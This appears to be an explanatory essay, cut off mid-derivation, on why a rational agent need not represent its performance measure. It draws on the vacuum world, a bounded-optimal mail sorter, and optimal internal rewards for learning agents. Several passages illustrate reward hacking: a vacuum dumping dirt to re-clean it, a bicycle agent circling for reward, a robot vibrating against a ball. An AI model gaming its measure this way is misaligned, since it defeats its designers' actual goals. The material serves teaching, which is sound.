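# Why a rational agent need not know or represent the measure it is judged by

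## Performance measures, agents and agent programs

In artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a system that chooses, from the actions open to it, the ones it can expect to do best by some standard of success, called its performance measure. The measure scores what happens in the world, and it belongs to whoever judges the agent, usually the designer and sometimes a user. The theory of rational agents does not require the agent's program to contain the measure in any form, such as a goal or a score that it tries to raise, and a program without it can still do as well as any program could.

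Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, each clean or dirty. The robot senses which square it is in and whether there is dirt there. It can move left, move right or suck. It follows one rule: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other square. The performance measure awards one point for each clean square at each time step, over 1,000 steps. Clean squares stay clean, and sucking always works. According to Russell and Norvig, no other agent has a higher expected score under these assumptions.

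The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in the book's third edition (2010) sets the short proof as an exercise. Points are counted after each action. If both squares start dirty, the fastest possible cleaning takes three steps: suck, cross over, suck. The rule does exactly this, earning 1 point after each of the first two steps and 2 after each of the remaining 998, for a total of 1,998. If only the far square is dirty, the rule crosses and sucks, which is also the fastest possible cleaning, and scores 1,999. In the remaining cases the whole floor is clean after the first step and the score is 2,000. So the rule earns the maximum from every starting position, whatever the odds of dirt, and even a robot that could see both squares at once would not beat it.

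The rule does not refer to points or to the 1,000 steps, and it does not represent a clean floor as valuable. Whether the rule is rational still depends on the measure. Russell and Norvig add a penalty of one point for every move, which makes the same rule irrational because the robot keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean. If each square starts dirty with probability one half, the penalty lowers the robot's average score from 1,999.25 to 1,000.25. Under the same penalty, a robot that checks each square once and then stays put averages 1,998.25.

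### The formal framework

Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Devika Subramanian had already set out the definitions behind this example more exactly in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They wanted a theory of bounded optimality, the property of having the best program that a given machine can run. This required them to distinguish an agent's behaviour from the code that produces it.

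A percept is whatever the agent's sensors deliver at one instant. The agent function, f, takes everything perceived up to time t and returns the action at time t. It is abstract, and one could in principle write it out as an enormous table. The agent program, l, is the code that a machine M (which Russell and Subramanian call the architecture) runs one time step at a time. At each step, M takes the program, the program's internal state and the current percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. Agent(l, M) is the agent function that the program produces on that machine. The machine can execute only a finite number of instructions per step, so the program may still be computing when the step ends, in which case the action may be to do nothing. Many agent functions therefore have no program that produces them on a given machine.

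An environment E consists of a set of states, a starting state X₀, a transition function f_e that gives the next state, and a perceptual filter f_p that determines what the agent perceives of the current one. Writing X(t), A(t) and O(t) for the state, action and percept at time t:

X(0) = X₀

X(t + 1) = f_e(A(t), X(t))

O(t) = f_p(X(t))

In the vacuum world, a state records the robot's position and the condition of both squares, which gives eight states. The filter hides the condition of the square the robot is not in, which leaves four percepts. Environments are deterministic in this version, though Russell and Subramanian note that none of their results depends significantly on that.

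An agent function running in an environment produces a single history of states, effects(f, E). The performance measure U assigns a real number to every such history. (Russell and Subramanian call U the utility function.) The value of an agent function is then

V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E)),

and if the designer has in mind a set of environments, each with a probability p(E), the value is the average over the set:

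V(f, **E**) = Σ p(E) V(f, E).

The vacuum rule's figure of 1,999.25 is an average of this kind, with one environment for each of the eight starting states. A program's value on a machine is the value of the agent function it implements there. A task environment consists of one or more environments and a performance measure.

Russell and Subramanian place U outside both the agent and the environment, as the definition of the problem the designer has to solve. They write that some agent designs may include an explicit representation of U, "but this is by no means required."

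This follows because U is a function of the environment's states, which do not include the program's internal states. Two programs that implement the same agent function on the same machine therefore get the same value, however different they are inside. A second vacuum cleaner's program might store the scheme of points, calculate the expected score of each action and pick the best, settling ties as the simple rule would. It would score the same as the simple rule if it finished its calculations within each time step. On a machine too slow for that, it would miss steps and score less.

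An agent also should not set the measure it is judged by. In *Intelligent Agents*, the corresponding chapter of the first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995) considered asking agents how satisfied they were with their own performance. They objected that some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves, so they insisted on a standard set by outside observers. The 2010 text of *Intelligent Agents* puts the point in terms of states, arguing that if success meant the agent's own opinion of its success, an agent could become perfectly rational just by changing its opinion. The fourth edition drops that passage from its discussion of performance measures but keeps the idea in its discussion of learning, where the standard has to be outside the agent because the agent must not adjust it to suit what it already does.

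The 1995 chapter states as firmly as the paper of the same year that an agent often needs no explicit knowledge of the measure to perform well. Its example, a program that computes square roots, is less convincing than the vacuum cleaner, whose rule contains no test of success. The program improves a guess by Newton's method and stops when the square of the guess is within 10⁻¹⁵ of the input. The chapter defines success as a root accurate to about 15 decimal places, so the stopping test is almost the same as the standard.

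### A measure inside the agent

Many agents do have something like a performance measure. Russell and Norvig describe a utility-based agent as having its own utility function, which is "essentially an internalization of the performance measure", and picking the action with the highest expected utility. They add that if this function agrees with the external performance measure, an agent that maximises its utility will be rational by that measure.

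Agreement between the two functions requires more than ranking all histories in the same order. Suppose an agent can either have a history worth 1 for certain or toss a fair coin between a history worth 0 and one worth 3. The toss is the better choice, because it is worth 1.5 on average. If the agent's internal function is the square root of the measure, the three histories keep their order, but the toss is now worth about 0.87 on average and the certain history is still worth 1, so the agent wrongly takes the certain history. Adding a constant to the measure or multiplying it by a positive number is harmless, because averages then keep their order.

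The condition also assumes that the agent can do the maximising in time. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that searches every line to the end of the game. It would pick the best move in each position but lose because it ran out of time.

Agreement is sufficient for rationality but not necessary, as the vacuum rule shows. The textbook remarks that the vacuum program "has no idea what its utility function is", yet it also holds that any rational agent must behave *as if* it had a utility function whose expected value it was trying to maximise. These statements are compatible because "as if" describes the behaviour from outside. Such a description need not be unique. The vacuum rule is also optimal under a measure that gives one point for each step at which both squares are clean and nothing when only one is, because it gets the whole floor clean as early as possible.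 Someone watching the robot could not tell which of the two measures its designer had in mind.

According to the preface of the fourth edition, earlier editions treated the objective as something that human designers supply to the system. In the new edition, Russell and Norvig drop the assumption that the system has a fixed and known objective. They write that a designer may have to build a system without knowing its performance measure. The designer may doubt that any written version would be right, or the system's future user may still be unknown. A taxi driver usually can't tell in advance whether a new passenger wants to travel fast or gently, and a personal assistant program starts out with no information about its owner's tastes. For most of the book, however, Russell and Norvig still assume that someone can specify the measure correctly.

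It is hard to write down a measure that matches what the designer wants. Suppose the designer of the vacuum cleaner scores it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A rational robot will, if it can, clean up the dirt, dump it back on the floor and clean it up again. This can happen even if the robot's internal function agrees perfectly with the written measure, because the fault is in the measure, which doesn't capture the designer's goal of a clean floor.

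### Three kinds of ignorance

It helps to separate three conditions that all pass for "not knowing the measure".

The vacuum rule does not represent its measure, U, and no part of the program computes U or anything like it. The designer may know U exactly, but the robot performs just as well without it.

The taxi driver does not know which function the measure is. A driver can understand several candidates, such as one that favours speed and another that favours a smooth ride, and still be unsure which this passenger would endorse. Evidence helps to resolve that uncertainty in a way that better calculation cannot. In the formal framework, a modeller can treat this uncertainty about the measure as uncertainty about the environment. The passenger's taste becomes a part of the environment's state that the perceptual filter hides from the driver, and a single U scores each journey according to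 that taste. The driver can then reason about the taste from evidence, as with any other unknown fact.

An agent may also be unable to observe its score, because U depends on the full history of states and the agent receives only percepts. Suppose the elaborate vacuum cleaner, which stores the exact scheme of points, starts in a clean square A. It cannot see square B, so until it moves there it cannot tell whether it is earning one point per step or two.

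A learning system may also observe its score without knowing the function that produces it, if it receives only a number after every step. Or it may observe everything relevant in the world and still have no score. Russell and Norvig mention a chess program that perceives that it has checkmated its opponent. The percept does not indicate that checkmate is a good thing, so the program needs a performance standard for that.

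### Two measures with no best policy in common

An agent can do without the measure only to a limited extent, because no single agent function is best under every measure. Suppose an agent must choose once between actions a and b, and has no percept that bears on the choice. Under one measure, U₁, the history that follows a scores 1 and the history that follows b scores 0. Under another, U₂, the scores are reversed. The only best agent function for U₁ chooses a, and the only best one for U₂ chooses b, so a function fixed without regard to which measure applies is not the best under at least one of them. Randomising does not help, because an agent that chooses a with probability r has an expected score of r under U₁ and 1 − r under U₂, and these cannot both be 1.

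The example generalises to any two measures U₁ and U₂ whose sets of best agent functions have no member in common, since no single function is then best for both. An agent that does reliably well across such measures must therefore behave differently depending on which one it is judged by, so information about the measure must somehow influence its behaviour.

How much a designer needs to know about the performance measure depends on how far the possible measures conflict. The vacuum cleaner can be scored with or without a penalty for moving, and the simple rule is best under only one of these schemes. A robot that checks each square once and then stays put is best under both, because it cleans just as fast and wastes no moves. A designer who did not know whether moving would be penalized could install that robot without risking a lower score. The designer needs only the information that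 distinguishes measures whose best policies differ.

In the simplest machines, the designer builds in all the information about the performance measure before the machine is switched on. *Designing Agents*, a section of another AI textbook, distinguishes the knowledge in the mind of an agent from the knowledge in the mind of its designer, and gives a thermostat as an example. The designer may find it difficult to work out the right temperatures for switching on and off, but the thermostat itself has very little to compute. The designer of the vacuum rule likewise decided what a good floor is and gave the robot only an instruction about dirt. This works as long as the designer knows the measure and the measure stays the same. A taxi with a new passenger every half hour must get some of the information through its sensors while it drives.

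## A mail sorter whose program contains no measure

A designer who builds everything in beforehand needs a way to find the right program. Russell and Subramanian show how to find it for an automated mail sorter, which scans the handwritten or printed zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The sorter has to act before the next letter arrives, or the letters jam.

Each letter is one episode, which ends when the machine puts the letter in a bin. The environment then supplies a new letter at random, with fixed odds for each kind. A letter scores 1 if it goes in the right bin, 0 if it goes in a wrong one, and something in between if it goes in the reject bin. The score for the whole history, U, is the sum of these scores. A program that does better on an average letter therefore does better over the machine's working life, and the designer can treat one letter as the whole problem.

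The sorter's program is a fixed sequence of decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes, that each read the zip code and recommend a bin. The designer needs only two facts about each procedure, its run time t in seconds and its quality q. Quality is the average score per letter that the machine would earn by following the procedure's recommendations. With these scores, q is the probability that the network reads the zip code correctly. The machine runs the procedures in order on the same scanned image. When time runs out or the sequence ends, it follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

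The time between letters varies, so the designer knows only how probable each deadline is. Russell and Subramanian call this a stochastic deadline. When the deadline arrives, the machine receives a signal, called a herald, and can act on it at once, so this design never jams. Russell and Subramanian treat deadlines mainly as a feature of U, because a deadline changes how much an action is worth at different times. The herald therefore gives the sorter a little information about its measure while it works, and the designer has to supply the rest.

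### The best program a machine can run

Let L_M be the set of all programs that the machine M can run. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in that set has a higher average score over the environments:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L_M,

where "argmax" means the program that gives V its greatest value. An older ideal, perfect rationality, asks for the best of all agent functions, including those that no program on the machine could produce. Bounded optimality leaves the measure alone and restricts the competition. This differs from a common approach in philosophy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes, of judging limited thinkers by how closely they approximate an ideal one. A bounded-optimal sorter may misread half its mail and still meet its standard in full.

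Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must do as well as any other. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has room for 2^67,108,864 different programs. One or more of these would have the best expected results in chess tournaments against grandmasters, though Russell and Subramanian have not identified which. Lieder (2020) describes resource rationality, a later and related idea in which the candidates are the heuristics that a human brain can execute.

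The designer does the maximising in this definition, because the designer chooses the program. A sorting program that worked out the best sequence afresh for every letter would be only one of the programs in L_M, and like the elaborate vacuum cleaner on a slow machine, it would lose points because of the time it spent calculating.

Russell and Subramanian make a similar point about a proposal by the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 defined a form of rationality that takes into account the time and effort spent on deliberation. As they interpret Good, the agent should carry out, for each decision, whichever computation leads to the best result. But finding that computation can itself take an enormous amount of computation, and the agent would have to do it before every decision, whereas a designer can do the work once, before the first letter arrives.

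### Choosing the procedures

When the deadline is fixed and known, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. The machine follows only one recommendation, so other procedures are unnecessary. When there is no deadline but each second of delay costs a fixed amount c, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest q − ct, because running another would only add to the cost of the delay.

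Russell and Subramanian illustrate stochastic deadlines with three procedures. A fast one has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, a medium one has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and a slow one has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. With a fixed deadline of 6 seconds, the medium procedure would be best, and with one of 8 seconds, the slow procedure would be. In their example, the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

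Suppose the machine runs all three, starting with the fast one. The fast procedure finishes after 2 seconds and the medium one after 7. The slow one would need until the fourteenth second, so it never finishes. The deadline comes before the machine has any answer with probability 0.2, and the score is then 0. With probability 0.5 it comes between 2 and 7 seconds, and the machine follows the fast procedure. With probability 0.3 it comes later, and the machine follows the medium one. The value of the program is

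0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The medium procedure alone also scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it finishes in time on half the letters and its quality is 0.5. The slow procedure alone finishes in time on only three letters in ten and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table gives the value of every sequence that runs its procedures in order of quality, first with these figures and then with the slow procedure's quality raised to 0.9.

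| Program | Slow procedure has quality 0.7 | Slow procedure has quality 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Fast, medium | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fast, slow | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fast, medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the original figures, four of these programs tie for best. With the higher quality, the slow procedure alone beats all of them.

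Such a change can come from the scoring alone. Suppose one letter in ten is in an old script that only the slow procedure can read, and the post office decides to award 3 points instead of 1 for each of these letters that reaches the right bin. The slow procedure's average rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and the other two averages stay the same. No sequence is best under both scoring schemes, so the designer has to find out which scheme applies.

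When there are many procedures, the designer needs an algorithm to choose the sequence. Russell and Subramanian give one that takes the procedures' qualities and run times and the probabilities of the deadlines, and returns an optimal sequence. The sorter receives only the sequence, not the calculation behind it. They also tested such sequences in a simulated sorter with 40 networks to choose from, in which slower networks were more accurate. The optimal sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence scored about 7 percent more on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

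### What the machine keeps

The sorter does retain some information about U. When time runs out, it needs a ranking of its procedures by quality to choose among the recommendations it has, and quality is an average of U.

The machine need not even store the ranking as a list. Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always a best sequence that runs its procedures in increasing order of quality. If a better procedure came just before a worse one, the machine would never follow the worse one's recommendation, so the designer could remove that procedure and let any later ones finish sooner. With the procedures in increasing order, the latest to finish is the best so far, so the machine could simply follow its recommendation. The ranking would then exist only as the order in which the procedures run.

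The ranking omits much of what the designer needed to choose the program. Raising the slow procedure's quality from 0.7 to 0.9 changes the best program without changing the ranking, so one cannot tell from the ranking that a sorter running the fast and medium procedures no longer has the best program.

The score for a rejected letter matters in the same way. Russell and Subramanian treat rejection as a procedure that takes no time and whose quality is the score U assigns to a rejected letter. A designer can put it at the start of the sequence so that the machine always has an answer. Suppose the slow procedure's quality is back at 0.7. If a rejected letter is worth 0.1, rejection followed by the medium procedure scores 0.30, and rejection followed by the slow one scores 0.28. If a rejected letter is worth 0.3, the scores are 0.40 and 0.42, so the slow procedure becomes the better choice,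 even though rejection ranks lowest of the three procedures in both cases.

The designer can do without some information about U by using a faster machine. Russell and Subramanian consider a family of measures that rank actions the same way but treat time differently, for instance by setting different deadlines. They build one program for the whole family by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, in sequence. In the example, the program does nothing at first, then runs the fast procedure twice, then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, it has at every moment an answer at least as good as the one the fast and medium procedures would have produced by then on the original machine.

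The program still has to stop at the right time. When a herald announces the deadline, the machine needs no further information. If each second lowers the score instead, there is no such signal, so the designer has to supply a target quality at which the program should stop. To work out that target, the designer must know how much each second lowers the score.

### Learning outside the sorter

So far the designer has known the quality of every procedure. Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who has to learn the procedures and their qualities from experience. A learning algorithm receives a set of training episodes, each with its score. For every possible run time, it returns one procedure and an estimate of that procedure's quality. The designer then uses the estimates to build a sequence of procedures as before.

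If each learned procedure comes within ε of the best one with the same run time, and each quality estimate is within ε_q of the truth, the finished program scores at most ε + 2ε_q below the best possible program. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence by ε_q and underrate a better one by the same amount. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. The guarantee holds only with a certain probability, but the designer can raise that probability by collecting more episodes.

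The learning algorithm uses scores, but as Russell and Subramanian note, it is external to the agent. The finished sorter receives images and heralds, but no scores. The learning algorithm does not need a formula for U either, as long as someone can score the training episodes. Russell and Subramanian leave open what happens when the agent does its own learning. They suggest that an agent whose program is too small for it to settle on one lasting design would have to keep rewriting that program as it became obsolete.

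### The objection that the sorter has no ends

Many philosophers would object to calling the sorter rational. In the decision theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, rationality depends on whether a person's own preferences are consistent with one another. If someone's preferences among uncertain prospects obey certain axioms, that person chooses as though maximising the average of some utility function, given some set of probabilities, where both the utilities and the probabilities are the person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* likewise treats utilities as a numerical representation of someone's comparative judgments.

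The sorter makes no such judgments. The post office sets its scores, and the designer supplies the probabilities of the deadlines. On this view, the designer is rational for choosing a good program, and the sorter is merely well made, like a good knife. We can still describe the sorter as if it had preferences, as we can the vacuum cleaner, but that does not make the preferences its own.

*Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* partly accepts this, arguing that once agents have limited computing power, rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer. Russell (2016), in *Rationality and Intelligence*, presents bounded optimality as a candidate definition of intelligence, in place of the older idea of rational agency. This avoids part of the dispute over the word "rational", but leaves open whether the intelligence is the sorter's or the designer's.

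Russell and Norvig raise a similar question about a clock in the 1995 text of *Intelligent Agents*. Suppose its maker foresaw that the owner would travel to Australia on a particular date, and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the right time, but "the intelligence seems to belong to the clock's designer". They call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. In the 2010 text, they write that a rational agent should be autonomous, meaning that it should learn what it can to make up for gaps and errors in its prior knowledge.

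The sorter has little autonomy. Each image affects where that letter goes, but misdirected mail never changes the sequence of procedures, so the sorter, like fixed rules generally, is vulnerable to changes in its environment. Still, autonomy in this sense is not the same as having goals. A clock that picked up the local time by radio would depend less on its maker's foresight than an ordinary clock does, but it still wouldn't have the goal of showing the right time.

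### Criterion and decision procedure

Moral philosophers have faced a similar problem. According to act utilitarianism, the right act is the available act that does the most good. Critics object that people cannot apply this in practice. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such arguments fail to separate an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. A theory can give such an account without recommending that anyone calculate which act does the most good. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views that make this separation indirect utilitarianism. For the mail sorter, U is the criterion and the sequence of networks is the decision procedure.

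*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) develops the distinction in detail. Railton defends objective consequentialism, which holds that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. Subjective consequentialism holds that people should always try to work out which act that is, and then do it. Railton rejects this view because calculating often leads to worse results. In an emergency, for example, someone who stops to calculate may act too late.

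Deciding how long to deliberate also leads to a regress, because a person would first have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Railton answers that people can develop standing dispositions to give more time to some decisions than to others. The sorter's fixed sequence serves the same purpose and avoids the difficulty that Russell and Subramanian found in Good's proposal.

Railton's main example is Juan, who has a commuting marriage and normally sees his wife, Linda, every other week. One week she seems depressed, so Juan makes an extra trip to be with her. He could have stayed home and given the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton stipulates that this would have done more good and that Juan knows it. Juan therefore does the wrong thing on this occasion. Yet he may have the best character available to him, because a Juan who was less devoted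 to Linda might become cynical and self-centred, and do less good over his whole life.

The sorter also does worse on some occasions than it could have. Suppose it runs the fast procedure and then the medium one, and the deadline falls at 6 seconds. It has only the fast procedure's answer by then, although the medium procedure would have finished if it had started first. Still, with the original figures, no other sequence has a higher average. Russell and Subramanian compare their shift from choosing actions to choosing programs with the shift in ethics from judging individual acts to judging policies. Railton's position differs slightly because he still judges acts one by one and counts Juan's trip as wrong.

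The distinction explains how an agent can satisfy a standard it does not use when it decides, but it does not fully answer the objection, because Juan does hold the standard. He visits Linda because he loves her, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton describes this as a counterfactual condition on Juan's motives, and accepts that real people can only try to meet it. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that even a background condition like this causes trouble for friendship, because the conditions governing a relationship help determine what sort of relationship it is.

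The sorter does not meet Railton's condition. If the post office changes its scoring so that the slow procedure alone is best, the sorter will keep running the procedures it has. The designer can meet the condition by installing a new program, and a learning algorithm that kept receiving scores and rebuilt the sequence from them would do much the same, but both are outside the sorter.

However, Railton does not make this condition part of what makes an act right. He imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people fail to follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. After that, nobody would be disposed to abandon Kantian habits if they stopped producing the best results, because nobody would remember the consequentialist standard. But while the demon lasted, those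 habits would still be the best available by that standard. The converts would be in the same position as the sorter, and their earlier selves would be in the position of its designers.

If "rational" means serving one's own ends, the objection shows that the sorter is not rational. It does not count against bounded optimality, which relates a program to a machine, a set of environments and a measure, no matter whose measure it is. But Juan's commitment can lead him to adjust when the measure changes, whereas the sorter depends on other people to adjust it. If the post office changes its scoring and nobody tells the designer, a sorter that runs the fast and medium procedures will score 0.02 per letter less than it could for as long as it stays in service.

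## A foraging agent that does better with a different reward

Unlike the mail sorter, many agents have an internal objective, a quantity that they compute and choose actions to increase. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, this quantity is usually the sum of the agent's rewards, which are numbers it receives at every step. Designers normally give an agent the same reward that they judge it by, but some agents do better by the designer's standard when they are given a different reward.

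Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated an agent that could eat at one place and drink at another. The measure was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not count towards it, but the agent's attempts to eat failed when it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for a step on which the agent was both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for a step on which it was only hungry. It therefore penalised thirst, although the measure did not. Every reward that beat the best one based only on hunger also penalised thirst. In their account natural selection chooses the reward, but a designer can also choose it.

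### The optimal reward problem

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, sets out the designer's version. Let G(R) be an agent whose internal reward is R, and let h be the history that results when it runs in its environment. The designer has a measure U, such as the average per step of the designer's own reward. From a set of candidate rewards, the designer picks

R* = argmax E[U(h)], taken over all R in the set,

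where E is the average over the histories that G(R) may produce. The agent tries to make the sum of R large, while the designer tries to make U large. If the set includes the designer's own reward, R* cannot score lower than that reward does, because the designer could always have picked it.

Choosing an agent's reward is a narrower version of the choice in bounded optimality. The reward is part of the agent's program, so a designer who compares rewards is comparing programs that run on the same machine and differ only in their reward.

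*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) distinguishes six types of agent. They differ in whether they have the designer's own reward or the best available one, and in how freely the designer can choose everything else about them, such as how far ahead they plan.

| Reward | Designer's usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
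|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own | A | B | C |
| Best available | D | E | F |

Each agent in the table scores at least as high as the one to its left and the one above it, because the designer had at least as many options to choose from. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments agent E scores strictly higher than agent B, which would mean that a better reward recovers some of the performance lost to the agent's limits.

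They also conjecture that the advantage vanishes for an unbounded agent. Without limits, the designer can choose any agent function, so agent C already has the best one for the measure, and a different reward cannot improve on it. The 2010 paper states this conjecture for agents E and F, but agent E can still fall well short of agent F. The paper's reasoning fits agents C and F, and Sorg's dissertation draws the conclusion for those two.

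Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so the experiments compare agents of types A and D, which have the same settings and differ only in reward.

### Looking for worms

The environment is a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor, and walls separate the corridors except at the left-hand end. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. The agent can move one square in any of four directions, or eat. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the right-hand end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise, and the measure is the average of this reward per step.

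In the first experiment, the bird can see the worm from anywhere. It learns a model of the environment by counting what has followed each action in each state. Before every move, it uses the model to work out how much reward it could collect over the next d steps after each possible action, where d is its planning depth. It takes the action with the highest total, choosing at random if several tie.

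The longest journey between worms takes six moves. The bird needs a seventh step to eat, and the reward arrives on the eighth. Once it has learned its way around, a bird that plans eight steps ahead can therefore always find a plan that ends in a reward. A bird that plans only four steps ahead often finds no such plan, so all its options look equally worthless and it moves at random until it gets close enough to the worm.

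Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a bonus for doing things it had not done recently. If c is the number of steps since the bird last took a given action in a given state, the bonus for taking it again is 1 − 1/c. That is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. The internal reward is a weighted sum:

R = β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c).

With β_E = 1 and β_c = 0, the reward is the designer's own. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, a search using simulated runs of 10,000 steps selected the best-performing pair of weights. The winning pair and the designer's own reward were then tested in 200 runs of 200,000 steps each.

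At depth 0 the bird does no planning, so it acts at random whatever its reward. At depths 8 and 9 the designer's reward already produces the best possible behaviour, a worm every 6⅓ steps on average. At the depths in between, the bonus helps a lot. At some of them, a bird with the best internal reward does at least as well as one with the designer's reward that plans two steps further ahead. The conjecture predicts this pattern, in which the advantage disappears once the limit on planning stops mattering.

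### Worse than chance

More planning would also have solved the problem in the first experiment, but not in the second, where the bird sees the worm only when they are on the same square. Its planning depth is effectively unlimited, but it treats its current percept (where it is, whether it is hungry and whether a worm is there) as the complete state of the world. It keeps no record of which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

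| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random action | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The unbounded agent remembers which corridors it has checked. After each meal, it finds the next worm in the first corridor it tries half the time and in the second the other half. This averages about 8⅔ steps per worm, which matches its score.

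The bird with the designer's own reward does about 700 times worse than random action. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that its model "hallucinates" food in places where it has found food before. Suppose the bird eats a worm at the end of the top corridor. Its model now contains one route to a reward, which is to go back there and eat a worm. So the bird steps away and comes back. There is no worm, and there won't be one until the bird has eaten somewhere else, because a new worm never appears where the last one was. Each wasted visit lowers the model's estimate of the chance of finding a worm there, from 1 to 1/2, then to 1/3 and so on, but the estimate never reaches zero. The model has no record of food anywhere else, so every other plan has an expected reward of exactly zero, and the bird keeps returning to the same square.

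The results fit this explanation. Singh and colleagues found that the bird ate 1.09 worms on average in runs of 10,000 steps, and fewer than two in runs twenty times as long. A bird that moves at random does not favor one square in this way and sometimes wanders into the right corridor.

This bird fails because its model mispredicts the results of its actions. Its internal objective exactly matches the performance measure, and it has time to finish its calculations.

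The best internal reward has a weight of 0.989 on the recency bonus and only 0.147 on eating. The bird's model is no better and still predicts food at the old square. But going back and forth over the same squares now earns less reward than walking down a corridor the bird has not visited for a while, so it searches the corridors systematically. The bonus for an action also recovers with time, so the bird never stops exploring, which is necessary because the worm keeps moving. The weight on eating is still needed because without it the bird would eat a worm only when it had not tried eating lately.

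The designer cares only about worms, but someone who tried to infer the designer's aims from these weights would conclude that exploring mattered almost seven times as much as eating. The designer's actual aim influences the bird's behaviour partly through the small reward for eating and partly through the search that set both weights.

### Other limits, other rewards

The best reward depends on the agent's weakness. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the shortest way to the worm leads through a dark room, where the bird's location sensor cannot tell two squares apart. With the designer's reward, the bird repeatedly goes in and out on the same side, expecting to emerge on the other, and eats 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward penalises visits to places that the bird's model predicts badly. With this reward, the bird takes the long way round and eats 0.0895 worms per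 step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room.

The best internal reward for an agent can reverse its designer's preferences. Sorg describes an agent whose designer values eating a worm at 0.04 and eating a fish at 1. To get a fish, the agent has to carry a worm to the water without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. If the agent runs for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, so the best internal reward gives a large reward for worms and a large penalty for fish. For runs of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward penalizes worms and rewards fish, so that worms do not distract the agent from learning to fish. An agent that uses the designer's own preferences as its reward gains from fishing only when runs reach about 40,000 steps.

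Sorg and colleagues built most of these worlds to expose a particular weakness, so the results show that the effect exists but not how common it is. They also tested one standard task designed by others, in which an agent learns to swing a two-jointed arm above a line. An extra reward for the height of the arm's tip helped at every setting except the one with the coarsest representation of the arm's position and speed.

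### When a changed reward is harmless

Changing the reward can also do a lot of damage. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It received a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the rest.

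Klassen reduces the problem to four points along a road. Each move between neighbouring points costs 1 in either direction, and the last move, from the fourth point to the goal, earns 100. Riding straight from the first point to the goal earns 97. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the fourth point, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still costs 1, so the agent gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. If it repeats this long enough, it outscores any agent that reaches the goal. Parr (2024) gives a similar example in *Shaping*, where a football-playing robot with a bonus for getting the ball may learn to vibrate against it and never try to score.

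The designer can fix the bicycle's reward by also subtracting 3 for every move back. Going forward and back then reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the bonus. This amounts to giving the four points the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adding the change in value to the reward for each move.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this in 1999. Their theorem concerns Markov decision processes, which are environments where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k of its face value, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Let Φ, the potential, be a function that assigns a number to every state. A bonus is potential-based if the agent receives, for moving from state s to state s′,

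F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding such a bonus to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses as the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

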